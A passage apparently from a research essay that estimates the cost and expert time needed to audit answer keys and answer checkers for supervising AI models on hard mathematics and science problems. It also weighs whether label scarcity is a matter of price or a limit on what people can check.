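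The table uses the earlier illustrative costs, which assume a rate of $85 an hour. A specialist problem requires two independent solutions of two hours each, and a research-level problem requires one solution that takes three eight-hour days.

| Labels audited, none wrong | Highest plausible error rate | Specialist problems | Research-level problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | $34,000 | $204,000 |
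| 300 | 1% | $102,000 | $612,000 |

In a small field, experts' time is a tighter limit than money. The two research-level audits would take 2,400 and 7,200 hours. If ten people in the world are qualified and each gives one day a month, the smaller audit takes two and a half years and the larger one seven and a half.

These limits also assume that the auditors notice every error. If they overlook half of the wrong labels, the true error rate could plausibly be 6% even when they find no errors in a sample of 100. They will also miss any mistake they share with the people who wrote the labels.

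Auditing a checker takes more labels than auditing an answer key. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the checker's error rates on the policy's own outputs, at both the start and the end of training. To show that a checker accepts no more than 3% of wrong answers, an auditor needs about 100 wrong answers, all of which the checker rejected. Finding these on 100 different problems means auditing about 500 problems if the policy fails on 20% of them and about 2,000 if it fails on 5%, so the audit takes more labels as the policy improves.

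### A matter of price or a limit on what anyone can check

Mallen and Belrose consider an AI system that writes complex software. Labelling code as secure or subtly insecure would be extremely expensive but possible, so they aim to draw out what the model knows with as few labels as they can. Burns and colleagues instead consider a future model that might write a million lines of code too complicated for anyone to supervise reliably.

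Most of the evidence on mathematics supports the first reading. The problems have definite answers, auditors who spent more effort corrected most of the faults they found, and proof checkers can do part of the work. The gap between judges with and without a reference answer also fits, because it shows how much one expensive label can help. Mallen and Belrose found that the best mix of cheap and expensive labels depends on the budget, which only matters if the expensive ones can be bought.

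Zhou and colleagues' results are about models working without labels, so they aren't evidence of a limit on expert oversight. An expert with several days might still find the mistake that Qwen2.5-72B missed. But the results do show that the cheap substitute for an expert is weakest on hard problems and strong models, which makes the price of oversight difficult to bring down.

The questions that people failed to settle are better evidence for a limit. An audit of Humanity's Last Exam left more than a quarter of its items unresolved, and Epoch AI removed several of FrontierMath's hardest problems. These figures probably overstate the limit, because some of the questions were badly written and people might have settled more of them with a larger budget.

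The blog experiment complicates both readings. The annotators could barely do the task, and paying them to spend more time on it might not have helped much. But correct labels were easy to get because the bloggers had stated their own gender. People can therefore oversee a model on questions they can't judge themselves if the answer is already recorded or will be known later, as with a forecast or an experiment. In those cases the obstacle is the wait or the cost of the experiment, which hiring more experts to give opinions won't reduce.

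For mathematics and science problems with a definite answer, then, label scarcity seems better described as a price than as a limit, although in the smallest fields labelling can take years of work by nearly everyone qualified. The case for a limit is stronger for long pieces of work with no recorded outcome. The methods for doing without labels are also weaker there, because nobody can tell whether they have worked. Calculating the gap recovered requires correct labels to test the student and to establish the ceiling, and Burns and colleagues checked their students against correct answers many times while developing their methods. A developer without such answers would have to assume that a method that worked on checkable problems also works on the rest.
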